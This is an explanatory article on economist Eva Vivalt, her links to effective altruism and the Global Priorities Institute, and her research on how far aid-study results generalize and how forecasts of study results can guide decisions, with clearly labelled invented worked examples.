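# Eva Vivalt, effective altruism and global priorities research

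## Who is Eva Vivalt, and how is she tied to effective altruism?

Eva Vivalt is a development economist at the University of Toronto. She studies how well the result of an aid study in one place predicts the result in another, and how researchers and policymakers use such results to make decisions. She has spoken at effective altruism conferences since 2015 and later directed the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford research institute that closed in July 2025.

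### Effective altruism and the choice of causes

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. *Eve McCormick on Effective Altruism*, a podcast guide from Hear This Idea, divides the movement into an intellectual project of working out which approaches improve lives the most and a practical project of putting time and money into those approaches.

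Someone who gives a tenth of her salary to buy mosquito nets is doing the practical part of effective altruism. Whether nets are the right thing to buy is a research question, and a fairly tractable one, since researchers can count malaria deaths and compare nets with other health programmes. It is much harder to decide whether global health is the right problem to work on at all. That decision is part of cause prioritization, which means comparing whole problem areas, such as global health or catastrophic risk, to decide where resources do the most good. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the movement, treats where to put money and resources as perhaps the central question in effective altruism. Answering it may require a judgement that no experiment will settle, such as how to weigh lives saved this year against a slightly smaller chance of a disaster that might never have come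 anyway.

Global priorities research is academic work, mainly in philosophy and economics, on how to allocate limited resources to do the most good. The definition in the EA Forum's *Global priorities research* includes comparing causes, as well as questions far removed from any donation, such as the Fermi paradox (why we see no sign of anyone else in so large a universe). At the Global Priorities Institute's *2nd Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, in July 2019, Christian Tarsney asked whether we can ignore the ethics of infinite worlds, while David Bernard looked for ways to estimate how a cash transfer in childhood affects adult income without waiting twenty years. Vivalt's own work is closer to Bernard's.

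GPI opened in January 2018. According to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*, it had £2 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the movement, and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors. In *Updates from the Global Priorities Institute and how to get involved*, its stated aim was to establish global priorities research as an academic field so that governments and international bodies could draw on it.

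### The early case for giving by randomized trial

The movement's early advice to donors was largely about global poverty and relied heavily on randomized controlled trials (RCTs). Robert Wiblin, who later interviewed Vivalt for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recalls promoting this approach at Giving What We Can, a group whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income.

A donor who pays for a school programme on another continent can't see firsthand whether it works, because other people receive the benefits. The charity's own figures don't help much. If enrolment rose from 75% to 80% after the programme began, the cause may have been a good harvest or a new government road. A randomised controlled trial (RCT) addresses this by choosing at random which villages get the programme. The two groups are then alike on average, so a later gap too large to be luck must be due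 to the programme. If programmes also differ greatly in what they achieve per dollar, choosing the right one can matter more than giving a bit extra to the wrong one, and trials offer a way to choose. Vivalt accepts the core of this reasoning, writing in *Forecasting Research Results* that people run RCTs because they know that they are sometimes wrong.

But the advice works only if a trial's result holds elsewhere. A trial shows what happened to the people in it, while the donor's money is spent somewhere else, some years later, and often through a different organisation. When donors first heard the advice, few people had checked systematically whether results hold across settings. Vivalt recalled in her interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Eva Vivalt’s research suggests social science findings don’t generalize*, that economists were then running many evaluations of deworming, bednets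 and similar programmes but putting much less effort into combining the results.

### Five terms and one example

Her work on this uses a few technical terms, which can all be illustrated with one example similar to her own. A ministry of education wants more children in school. It could pay poor families if their children attend, which economists call a conditional cash transfer, or spend the same money on free school meals. The figures in this example are invented.

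An impact evaluation is a study that estimates what a programme caused. Say that a neighbouring country draws 100 villages by lot out of 200 and offers the transfers there. A year later 80% of children in those villages are in school, against 75% in the other hundred. The estimated effect is 5 percentage points. (Not every impact evaluation randomizes, but the ones that do need fewer assumptions.)

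Before hearing about the trial, the ministry's officials thought transfers would raise enrolment by about 3 points, give or take 2. That is their prior, which is what a person believes about an effect, and how uncertain they are, before seeing a study's result. If the trial's margin of error is also 2 points, the prior and the trial deserve equal weight, and the officials should now expect a rise of 4 points.

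That calculation assumes the trial took place in the officials' own country. External validity, or generalizability, is how well a result found in one setting predicts the result in another. Vivalt's illustration is that it is easier to raise enrolment from 75% than from 99%. A gain of 5 points is impossible from 99%. Most differences between places are less obvious. Suppose that effects in the two countries typically differ by a further 2 points, for reasons nobody can list. Even a sound trial is then weaker evidence about the officials' schools than about the ones it studied. The squares of the two errors add, so the trial's variance as a predictor of the effect at home is 4 + 4 = 8, while the prior's is still 4. The weight on the trial drops from a half to 4/(4 + 8), or one third, and the officials should expect a gain of about 3.7 points.

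Next, two more countries report trials, with effects of 1 point and 6 points. A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies of the same question. Here the plain average is 4. A real meta-analysis would give more weight to the more precise studies, because small studies sometimes produce large effects by luck, and Vivalt thinks readers of research should discount small studies more than they do. The average also doesn't show whether the three results differ only because each trial happened to sample different children or because transfers work better in some countries than in others. Including more children in each trial would reduce only the differences due to sampling.

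Whether the ministry should run its own trial before choosing depends on the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to be if one learns something before making it. If transfers are equally likely to raise enrolment by 1 point or 5, and school meals reliably raise it by 3.5, the ministry would choose meals without a trial, because the expected gain from transfers is only 3 points. A perfect trial would have an even chance of showing that transfers add 5 points, in which case the ministry would switch to them. Otherwise it would stay with meals. The expected gain would then be 4.25 points, so the trial would be worth 0.75 points of enrolment, to be weighed against its cost. If meals reliably added 6 points instead, no result could change the choice, and the trial would be worth nothing to the ministry, however little it knew about transfers.

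Vivalt made the same point to Wiblin and Harris without the arithmetic. She said the studies most worth running are those where people don't know in advance what will happen and the programme has a real chance of beating the best alternative.

### From Berkeley to Toronto

According to her *Extended Bio* and later forum posts, Vivalt earned a master's degree in development studies at Oxford, then a doctorate in economics and a master's in mathematics at Berkeley. She then spent two years at the World Bank and held a research post at New York University, according to the World Economic Forum's *Eva Vivalt*. She also founded AidGrade, a research organisation that collects and combines impact evaluations in international development. The results in AidGrade's database varied far more than she had expected, and the paper she wrote about this became her job market paper, the one a young economist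 shows to departments that are hiring. By 2018 she was a lecturer at the Australian National University, and she then moved to Toronto.

Vivalt runs trials herself, as well as doubting how well their results generalise. When she spoke to Wiblin and Harris, she was one of four principal investigators on a basic income experiment for Y Combinator Research, the research arm of a Silicon Valley start-up investor. The team planned to give about 1,000 randomly chosen people, most of them fairly young and fairly poor, $1,000 a month for three or five years, with about 2,000 more in a control group. It would track work, health, education and use of time, partly through a phone app that asked people what they were doing at that moment. Vivalt did not want to publish most of the results before the three-year group had finished, because the public might remember an early finding even if later results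 differed. By 2023 she was working on what she described as the three largest guaranteed-income programmes in the United States.

Vivalt writes as Eva on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. When readers there discussed the results of a guaranteed-income trial, in which gains in reported well-being did not last, she pointed out that a one-year study might have led the team to conclude wrongly that the money made people lastingly better off. She thought the strongest explanation for the fading gains was that people get used to having more money, but she offered several others. One was that people's hopes were disappointed. Almost everyone who left a job expected to find an acceptable new one within six months, but only about a third did.

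### Her record in the movement

Vivalt's ties to effective altruism are personal as well as professional. Wiblin introduced her in 2018 as a member of Giving What We Can, so her doubts about aid evidence are those of someone who had joined a group that urges people to give. A biography for Metascience 2019, a conference on the study of research, lists effective altruism among her interests. She and Bobbie Macdonald have also studied how to make people less squeamish about "clean meat", which is grown without raising an animal, a question that matters to the movement's animal welfare wing. Reminding people of other unnatural foods they already liked seemed to work best, though she cautioned Wiblin against relying too heavily on that result. Negative remarks about clean meat changed opinion more than almost anything else the two researchers tried.

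Her main talks and interviews for this audience are these:

| Date | Occasion | Published text |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Talk at EA Global: San Francisco, on AidGrade | Short abstract, no transcript |
| May 2018 | Interview with Wiblin and Harris | Full transcript |
| Probably 2019 | EA Global talk on forecasting research results | Full transcript, lightly edited |
| 2020 | Asia-Pacific conference talk, on choosing causes under uncertainty | Short abstract, no transcript |
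| April 2021 | Podcast interview on evidence-based policy and forecasting | Episode notes |

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the EA Global conferences for people who already know the movement's ideas well. In the 2015 talk, Vivalt presented AidGrade's "living" meta-analyses, which researchers update as new studies appear, and discussed why it is hard to tell whether an intervention works. The talk appeared on the EA Forum on 28 August 2015 as "Global poverty II".

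The forecasting talk is harder to place, because its transcript gives neither date nor venue. The bibliography entry for Vivalt's *Forecasting research results* (2020) gives 18 February 2020, which is more likely to be the day the text went online than the day she spoke. In the talk she mentions a Berkeley workshop "in December", a website still in beta, and a call for projects "later this year", all of which suits 2019. *EA Global* met in San Francisco on 21–23 June of that year, with a London conference to follow. San Francisco seems the better guess, since a talk in London would have left little of the year for everything she was promising.

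Hear This Idea's 2021 interview, *Eva Vivalt on Evidence-Based Policy and Forecasting Social Science*, covered how poorly the results of development studies generalize, and then what that might mean for longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter most. The second topic was much closer to GPI's work than to AidGrade's.

By then she had known the institute for some time. OxTalks, Oxford's seminar listings, listed her on 17 March 2018, about two months after GPI opened, as co-organiser of a lecture by the economist Sylvain Chassang on subsidies for new technology. Her fellow organisers were the philosopher Hilary Greaves, GPI's founding director, and Michelle Hutchinson, who had come to GPI from running Giving What We Can, according to 80,000 Hours (2017). Vivalt also spent time at GPI as a visiting researcher, according to the University of Toronto's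 *Eva Vivalt*. In April 2023 she announced that she would take leave from Toronto to succeed Greaves. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, she wrote that she would return to Toronto that autumn to teach, and that she meant to continue her own research, including the income trials, while running the institute.

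## How well does one aid study predict the next, and what should donors do about it?

Vivalt told Wiblin and Harris that other researchers tell her they already knew how much aid results vary, but that they give funders and the public a much simpler story. In *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Impact Evaluation*, Vivalt (2015) pointed out that even similar programmes in similar places had produced different results. Anyone with enough studies can measure how serious the problem is by hiding one study, predicting its result from the others, and checking how far off the prediction is.

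### Six studies of school meals

Vivalt (2020) ran the full version of this test in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, using 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of programme, from bed nets and deworming to rural electrification. Two people entered every figure separately, and a third settled any disagreement. According to Vivalt's (2019) slides of the same title, 474 of the papers were randomized trials, and she included unpublished working papers as well as journal articles.

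Most of the 15,000 estimates can't be used for prediction, because two papers are only comparable if they measure the same outcome. For the 2019 version, Vivalt kept only outcomes that at least three papers shared, and one result per outcome from each paper, which left 576 results from 251 papers.

She explained the method to Giving What We Can with six papers on how school meals affect attendance. Take one paper out, run a meta-analysis of the other five, compare the answer with the paper left out, then do the same for each of the six. Here it is with invented results, and with a plain average in place of a proper meta-analysis:

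| Study | Effect on attendance (percentage points) | Average of the other five | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| B | 1 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| C | 3 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| D | 4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| E | 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| F | 12 | 2.4 | 9.6 |

The average effect is 4 points. The prediction has the right sign for five of the six studies. The median miss is 3 points, or three quarters of the average effect. Another common measure, the root-mean-squared error, is the square root of the average squared miss. It is 5.2 points, or 1.3 times the average effect. It is larger than the median miss because squaring gives studies A and F most of the weight.

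### How much of the disagreement is real?

Some of the spread in the table could be sampling error, or luck in who ended up in each study. Vivalt's model separates this from real differences between places. It treats each study's result as the true effect in that place plus sampling error, with the true effects varying around an overall mean. The variance of the true effects is tau-squared, the between-study variance.

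The variance of the six invented results is 22.8. Suppose sampling error alone moves each study's result by about 1 point, giving a sampling variance of 1. Then tau-squared is roughly 22.8 − 1 = 21.8. Its square root is 4.7 points, so the true effect typically differs from the mean by more than the mean itself.

I-squared is the share of the total variance that is not sampling error:

I² = tau² / (tau² + sampling variance) = 21.8 / (21.8 + 1) = 0.96

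Each measure has a drawback. Tau-squared is measured in squared units of the outcome, so you can't meaningfully compare its value for attendance with its value for children's height. I-squared has no units, but it depends on how precise the studies are. If every study is very large, sampling error almost vanishes and I-squared approaches 1, even if the true effects differ only slightly between places.

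In Vivalt's 2019 slides, I-squared is 0.96 across 36 studies of conditional cash transfers and school enrolment. Yet this is one of the few pairings of intervention and outcome for which she could predict the sign of another study's effect at least 90% of the time. A high I-squared does rule out the possibility that the studies would agree if they were larger. In the same slides, sampling error accounted for just 9% of the variation across her data.

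### Three numbers for the same problem

Hear This Idea quotes two main results from the published paper. For the median pairing of programme and outcome, an inference about another study has the correct sign about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If one predicts a study's result from the average effect alone, the median ratio of the root-mean-squared error to that average is 2.49. Vivalt (2025) repeats these results in *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline*, rounded to 60% and 2.5.

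After their 2018 interview, Wiblin emailed Vivalt for a rule of thumb and reported that the median prediction misses the next study's value by 99%. So if the prediction is X, the result is about as likely to fall outside the range from 0 to 2X as inside it.

A median error of 99% and a ratio of 2.49 can both be right because the ratio squares the errors. Half of all predictions can miss by less than 99% while a few miss by a factor of five or ten, and squaring gives those few most of the weight, as it did with studies A and F. The average error lies in between, at about one and a half times the average effect. Wiblin gave it as 0.18 against an effect of 0.12, in standardized units, which put different outcomes on one scale. The sign test ignores size, so it would count a prediction of 2.4 for study F as a success. Between the 2019 and published versions of the paper, the sign test's success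 rate fell from 67% to 61% and the ratio rose from 2.15 to 2.49, so the estimates are less precise than their decimal places suggest.

Vivalt is wary of any single figure. In the comments under Wiblin's *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all...* (2018), she wrote that she had been reluctant to give him one. She preferred tau-squared, but noted that how much variation remains unexplained depends on the model used.

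The 61% figure measures how often the sign of a result is predicted correctly, which is different from how often programmes help people. Hear This Idea's write-up treats the two as the same when it says that if the evidence favours an intervention, "in almost 40% of cases, it ends up hurting people (or vice versa)". If a programme had no effect anywhere, about half its studies would still come out slightly above zero and half slightly below, by chance. Predictions of the sign would be wrong half the time, even though the programme had hurt nobody. Microfinance and financial literacy training look a bit like this in the 2019 slides, with sign predictions only slightly better than 50% for most outcomes. The 61% is also the figure for the median pairing, so it doesn't directly measure the share of programmes that do harm. Some may well do harm, but finding out would require looking at how large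 the negative results are and how sure we can be of them.

In an early version of Vivalt's paper, after one positive and statistically significant result, the next study had only a 32% chance of producing another. This figure is easy to misread, because many studies are too small to detect an effect even where the programme works. Vivalt pointed this out when Giving What We Can asked her about the figure, though she also said it called for some caution.

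### Which results travel better

Small programmes run by charities or academics tend to show larger effects than large ones run by governments. In the 2019 slides, effects in government-run programmes were about 0.06 standard deviations smaller than in those run by academics or non-governmental organisations (NGOs). That gap is half of the average effect Wiblin reported. It remained when Vivalt controlled for the number of people studied, so size doesn't fully explain it.

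She offered several possible reasons. An NGO may manage the work better or spend more effort on each person. It may start where the need is greatest, in which case a smaller average effect after expansion is no cause for concern. Or the benefit may partly come at other people's expense. A small loan can help one shopkeeper take customers from another, but that advantage disappears once every shopkeeper has a loan.

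Vivalt told Wiblin and Harris that she could find no statistically significant relationship between results from the same country. She disagreed with the common claim among policymakers that a study from their own country at least shows what works there. Results may not carry over even within a country, for example from Massachusetts to Texas.

Vivalt told Hear This Idea that the best indication a result would hold elsewhere was a short path from the programme to the outcome. A conditional cash transfer pays families for sending their children to school, so it is unsurprising that more children go. Microfinance needs far more to go right. Borrowers must lack other sources of credit but live somewhere with enough trade to make a loan profitable. The path from bed nets to less malaria is short, and Vivalt could also usually predict whether that effect would be positive or negative.

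All these patterns are correlations, as she stressed to Wiblin. Most of the underlying studies are randomized, but nobody randomly assigned programmes to governments and NGOs, or randomly chose which places to study. If governments tend to take on harder districts, their programmes will look worse than those of NGOs even if governments run them just as well.

### Advice for donors

Giving What We Can asked Vivalt whether donors should be much more confident in a charity whose own programme has been evaluated, such as GiveDirectly. She thought so, though she saw reasons to sometimes support charities that haven't been studied. The school meals example shows why an evaluation of a charity's own programme is so useful.

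Suppose a charity has run a trial in its own district and found a gain of 10 points, with a standard error of 3. The trial is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if repeated many times, and its expected squared error is 3² = 9. The model takes a weighted average of this result and the 4-point mean of the six studies elsewhere, because a result as high as 10 is more likely to be partly due to luck. The charity's own trial gets a weight of 21.8 / (21.8 + 9), or 71%, which is the I-squared formula again. The best estimate is then about 8.2 points.

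The blended estimate is biased towards results from elsewhere, but it is more accurate, with an expected squared error of about 6.4 instead of 9. Without the charity's own trial, a donor would have to use the average of 4, with an expected squared error of at least 21.8. A charity's own evaluation is more useful when results vary more between places.

Statisticians call this the bias-variance tradeoff. Prediction error comes from bias, variance (how much an estimate varies from sample to sample), and noise that no method removes. Vivalt thinks economists focus too narrowly on bias. She wasn't sure what researchers should do, since there may be a case for publishing unbiased estimates and letting readers adjust them. But she told Wiblin and Harris that effective altruists making a decision should care about the total error.

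Donors should also look at the spread of results. Two programmes might each average 4 points, one ranging from 3 to 5 and the other from −2 to 12. Vivalt gave Giving What We Can an argument for each. A bad result can create distrust, and people mind losses more than they enjoy gains, which favours the steadier programme. But if there are poverty traps, so that a small gain fades and only a large one gets a family out for good, the chance of a 12-point gain may be worth having. To choose between the two, a donor needs some view of how poverty works.

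Vivalt has warned briefly about cherry-picked evaluations. A charity with six evaluations can put only the best result on its website. The available results can also be skewed without any dishonesty. Many evaluations collapse before they produce a result, and Vivalt suspects that the ones that survive come disproportionately from places where the programme was better run. Selective publication can skew the results further. *Generalisability*, a chapter in an online guide to trial design, describes a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented. Nudges in academic journals raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points in 126 trials by two American nudge units. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the difference. Vivalt doubts that it explains much of the variation in her own data,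 so donors shouldn't assume the 70% figure applies to aid.

None of this made her want fewer studies. "If you need certainty, then you should be doing more studies, not less," she told Hear This Idea, and she wanted more of them to be local. The money should go where a result could change a decision, though there is a catch. In work with a modelled policymaker, she found that the benefit of each extra study falls quickly, and that a study is most useful in a given place when it has the least external validity. If a place is unusual, studies from elsewhere are a poor guide to it, so a new trial there is informative. For the same reason, the new trial is a poor guide to anywhere else. Whoever pays for it should expect to learn mostly about that one place. (Where nobody can afford a trial, averaged expert forecasts may be a partial substitute.)

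### Do mechanisms travel better than effect sizes?

In *The Generalizability Puzzle*, an article in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster of J-PAL, a research network that runs trials, argue that the useful lesson from a trial is why people responded as they did. They think a donor should then check whether the same reason applies in the new place, instead of comparing effect sizes.

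Bates and Glennerster discuss a trial in rural India, where parents received a kilo of lentils each time they brought a child for vaccination and a set of metal plates at the end. Full immunization reached 39% around the camps with incentives, against 6% in the control villages. Lentils may not appeal to parents in Sierra Leone, but people everywhere put off things that prevent future illness, and many other trials have found that small costs deter them. Bates and Glennerster therefore consider the evidence for this programme much stronger than the single trial that tested it. They suggest four steps: spell out the theory, check that local conditions fit it, weigh the evidence for the general behaviour, and ask whether anyone can deliver the programme.

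They used the first two steps in Rwanda, where the government wanted to know whether to copy a programme from Kenya. There, a ten-minute video and some statistics about HIV rates among older men had cut teenage pregnancies with such men by more than 60%. A two-week survey found that most Rwandan girls already knew older men were more likely to be infected. They also overestimated the overall risk. Among students, 42% thought that more than a fifth of men in their twenties had HIV, when the true figure was below 2%. Accurate statistics might therefore have led to more unprotected sex, and J-PAL advised against the programme.

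This reasoning is impressive, and averaging past effect sizes would not have produced it. But nobody ran the programme in Rwanda, so the prediction is untested, and Bates and Glennerster admit that the programme might have worked there.

According to Wiblin, Glennerster thinks generalizability is much less of a problem than Vivalt does, and isn't convinced by how Vivalt measures it. Vivalt replied in the comments, agreeing that people care too much about having a study from their own country and that programmes built on a clear theory should be easier to predict. But she worried that small details of implementation might often cancel out the benefit of knowing the mechanism. She said she had no convincing evidence for this yet, and hoped she was wrong.

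She had been blunter in the interview, saying that most stories about why a programme worked in one place and failed in another are made up after the fact and aren't very credible. One reason may be that fewer than 10% of the papers in AidGrade's collection set out how the programme was supposed to work. Readers often have to supply the causal chain themselves, usually after seeing the result.

The two sides also differ over what counts as a failure. If handing out food at clinics proved too difficult in Sierra Leone, Bates and Glennerster would say that the delivery had failed but the lesson about incentives still held. That distinction is reasonable for a social scientist, but a donor who paid for children to be vaccinated would lose the money whether the delivery failed or the lesson was wrong.

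Vivalt tested how much of the variation in results could be explained by picking the one study characteristic that best accounted for it within each pairing of intervention and outcome. For deworming and weight-for-height, tau-squared fell from 0.0189 to 0.0053. That is a big drop, but with only five studies, a characteristic can easily fit by chance. For cash transfers and enrolment, with 36 studies, it fell only from 0.0010 to 0.0008. This isn't quite a fair test of Bates and Glennerster, since a characteristic such as sample size isn't really a mechanism. A better test would have people write down, before the trial starts, where a mechanism should work, and then count how often they are right.

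### Local knowledge and GiveWell's adjustments

Wiblin went further than Vivalt. He wrote that if published trials are less informative than people thought, we should rely more on our prior beliefs and everyday experience. Useful knowledge may be more "local and tacit", and less universal, than the movement had assumed. If so, people would do better to get to know one organisation or problem very well and work through that. But Vivalt called empirical work "the only game in town". Wiblin said he was still unsure, and he noted the main difficulty, that personal experience may not generalize either.

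GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, adjusts trial results for the places where the money will go. Deworming is the best-known case. Much of the argument for it rests on a Kenyan trial that took place during severe El Niño flooding, when hookworm infection may have been two or three times its usual rate. Hear This Idea reported in 2021 that GiveWell adjusted the trial's results "by 13%" and also accounted for the different worm burdens of different countries. The 13% was a multiplier in GiveWell's models of that period, not a 13% reduction, so GiveWell kept only about an eighth of the measured benefit. The multiplier reflected doubt about whether the result would hold up at all, while the worm-burden figures accounted for differences between places. Even after both adjustments, GiveWell ranked deworming among the most cost-effective programmes in global health.

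Adjusting for worm burden is the kind of modelling Vivalt favours. The results of health programmes varied more than almost anything else in her data, but the differences shrank a lot once she adjusted for how common the disease was at the start. Donors can look up infection rates before giving, though it is much harder for them to find out whether a village has the right sort of economy for microfinance.

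## Can forecasts of study results improve decisions?

In her EA Global talk on forecasting, Vivalt argued for deliberately collecting what researchers, officials and the public know about a program's likely effects before a study's results come in. A trader who has spent twenty years in a village, for example, may have a fair idea whether small loans would help there, even though no database records what she knows.

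### Too many reasons and too few studies

Vivalt starts with a policymaker who wants more children in school and has to choose between cash transfers and school meals. She calls this a best case because researchers have run many randomized trials of both. But most of those trials took place somewhere else, any local trial took place in the past, and the error in a prediction based on other places can easily be as large as the effect itself.

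Modelling the differences between places could help, but there are usually too few studies to do it well. A policymaker might want to say that transfers worked in one country because few children were enrolled to begin with, the payments were large and the government attached certain conditions. She could then adjust for each of these at home. Hundreds of local factors might matter, though, and a typical programme has five studies at best. With five results, almost any four factors can produce a formula that fits all five exactly but is probably useless for predicting a sixth, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

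People combine this kind of information all the time without a formula. An official who has watched several programmes fail has learned things about roads, teachers and local politics that she couldn't list, and her guess about the next programme draws on them. Vivalt concludes that if such priors are "at least somewhat informative", they are worth collecting and using alongside the studies, especially where there is no trial.

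Forecasts that are only somewhat accurate can still improve a policymaker's prediction if she gives them a small weight, just as a ministry can learn something from a neighbouring country's trial. But she has to know roughly how inaccurate they are, because trusting them too much could make her prediction worse. Someone therefore has to compare past forecasts with the study results.

### The Social Science Prediction Platform

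Vivalt and the Berkeley economist Stefano DellaVigna run the Social Science Prediction Platform, which has collected forecasts since 2020. Before a research team has results, it posts a short survey describing its study. Forecasters state the effect they expect and can later compare their answers with the outcome. Recent surveys have covered cash grants to small businesses in Iraq and a year of flexible unpaid leave at a Chinese travel company.

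Anyone can sign up, but a paid panel answers most of the surveys. DellaVigna (2025) shared an advertisement offering panelists $400 a year, plus $300 for high accuracy. A survey typically gets about 50 responses. When the *Journal of Development Economics* accepts a study's design before seeing any results, it encourages the authors to post the study on the platform.

One argument for a single website is that professors will stop answering if hundreds of teams each write to the same few of them. Vivalt told Wiblin and Harris that by 2018 she was getting roughly one email a week from researchers who wanted advice on collecting priors. A shared site can also show when a team saw its forecasts. Researchers who want help with a design need the forecasts early, while those who want to prove that the forecasts didn't influence their analysis should look only at the end.

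Vivalt hopes forecasts will guide decisions where no trial exists and help researchers choose which trials to run. She also thinks they could make null results easier to publish. A journal may reject a null result as dull, but the same result is interesting if fifty experts had predicted a large gain. Chris Blattman, who ran a ten-year follow-up of a successful anti-violence programme, says in a testimonial for the Social Science Prediction Platform that the forecasts helped show why his unexpected findings mattered. Tracking people's forecasts across many studies should also show who forecasts well.

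### Which trial is worth paying for?

Suppose a ministry can buy school meals that reliably raise enrolment by 4 percentage points. For the same money, it could pay for text messages to parents or for mentoring, neither of which anyone has tested. It asks ten people to forecast how much each of these two programmes would change enrolment. All the figures are invented.

| Programme | Ten forecasts (points) | Average | Expected gain if a trial comes first | Value of the trial |
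|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Mentoring | −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 3 | 4.9 | 0.9 |

Without a trial, the ministry buys meals, since both alternatives have an average forecast of 3. If each forecast is equally likely to be right, and a trial would show which one is, the ministry would still buy meals after any trial of text messages, because no forecast for them is above 4. For mentoring, there is a three in ten chance that the effect is 5, 7 or 9 points, and the ministry would then switch. With a mentoring trial, its expected gain is therefore (7 × 4 + 5 + 7 + 9) / 10 = 4.9 points.

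If the programme will cover 20,000 children, 0.9 percentage points means 180 more of them in school. A trial that costs as much as keeping 100 children in school would be worth running. If the programme will cover only 10,000 children, the same trial would gain 90, which is fewer than 100, so the ministry should not run it.

The example treats disagreement between forecasters as a measure of uncertainty about the programme, which is only roughly right. Some forecasters disagree because they are careless, and sometimes they all agree and are wrong. It helps to ask each forecaster for the whole range of effects they think possible, as Vivalt wants to do.

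In practice, forecasts vary more for some outcomes than for others. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) piloted the platform's methods with 106 people, who made 772 forecasts about three trials in Africa. The researchers sent the survey to GiveWell and GPI, among others. For a teacher-training programme in Rwanda, forecasts of the effect on dropout had a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 0.34 for the effect on test scores. If the trial could measure only one of the two, test scores look like the better choice.

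### Professors, typists and crowds

The main evidence in Vivalt's talk that such guesses contain information came from a typing task. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) recruited nearly 10,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to alternately press "a" and "b" for ten minutes. The workers were split among 18 incentive schemes. Some earned a bonus for every 100 points, some had to wait weeks for their bonus, and others typed for charity. DellaVigna and Pope then told 208 academics the average score under three of the schemes and asked them to predict the average for the other 15.

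The academics' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores, and it was more accurate overall than 96% of the individual academics. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first few people:

| Number of forecasts averaged | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 169 |
| 5 | 114 |
| 20 | 99 |
| All 208 | 93 |

The error of 93 points is about 5% of the average score. Averaging forecasts helps because high guesses offset low ones. It doesn't correct mistakes that everyone makes, which is why adding 188 academics to the first 20 barely reduced the error.

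Vivalt told her audience that professors, students and Mechanical Turk workers were about equally accurate, which is true of how they ranked the schemes. The workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results, against 0.83 for the academics. But the workers were much worse at predicting the actual scores, mainly because many of them underestimated how fast everyone would type. A policymaker who only has to choose between two programmes of equal cost could therefore do well by asking the workers, while one who needs to know whether a programme is worth its cost should prefer the academics.

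When an audience member found the professors' performance worrying, Vivalt replied that the workers knew the setting, so the test might not have been the fairest. But academics who had used Mechanical Turk in their own research forecast no better than those who hadn't, which is some evidence against this explanation. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and having written a paper on the relevant topic made no difference.

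The results of typing experiments are also much easier to predict than those of aid programs. The forecasters had three real results from the same population to start from, and the schemes differed by about one paragraph of instructions. A ministry considering a mentoring program has neither advantage. Otis's *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds* used seven large experiments in settings from Kenya to Sweden, with outcomes such as consumption and employment. Individual experts picked the better of two policies 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

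Vivalt has also simulated group decisions, and adding a decision-maker sometimes improved the outcome more than adding a study. The six invented school-meals studies show how that can happen. Their average predicts the effect in a new place with an expected squared error of about 25.6. A seventh study would lower this only to 25.1, because nearly all of the error comes from differences between places. Suppose one official's guess has an expected squared error of 30, of which 10 comes from a mistake she shares with her colleagues and 20 from her own. Averaging her guess with one colleague's lowers the error to 20.

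If 28 of the 30 were shared, adding the colleague's guess would lower the error only to 29. The guesses also have to contain some real information. If a thousand people know nothing about school attendance, their average guess will be very stable but unrelated to actual attendance.

### Good news and bad news

Decision-makers also need to revise their beliefs sensibly when they see a study's results. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested whether they do with 400 people at development-bank workshops, over video calls and near the cafeterias of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level government staff. The rest were split roughly equally between researchers and practitioners (operational staff at aid agencies).

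Participants imagined a cash transfer or school meals programme in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled. They assigned probabilities to the possible effects and then saw two hypothetical study results, randomly set to be either better or worse than they expected. Some also saw wide or narrow confidence intervals. Participants then assigned probabilities again, so that Vivalt and Coville could calculate how much weight each person had put on the new evidence.

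People gave good news more weight than bad news. Vivalt told Wiblin and Harris that someone who expects a gain of 3 points and sees a result of 5 will accept 5, but if the result is 1 they may settle on 2. In the full sample, good news roughly doubled the odds that a person would put more weight on the new results than on their prior. The answers were noisy, though. Only 55% implied a weight between zero and one, and among those the difference between good and bad news was small and not statistically significant.

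The evidence is weaker for what Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect, the failure to update enough more on precise results than on less precise ones. Participants seemed to show it, but the effect was significant in only one of the three main tests. They did react to uncertainty when dividing up real money. Those who saw wide confidence intervals gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to further research. People also came closer to the correct weights when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals, and researchers could easily make that change.

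Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant reading six new studies to see how much the two biases matter together. The participant ends up expecting a gain of 4.5 points, while an unbiased reader would expect 4.1, which is a minor error by the standards of aid evidence. The overconfidence looks more serious, because the participant's 95% range is 2.2 points wide when it should be 3.2.

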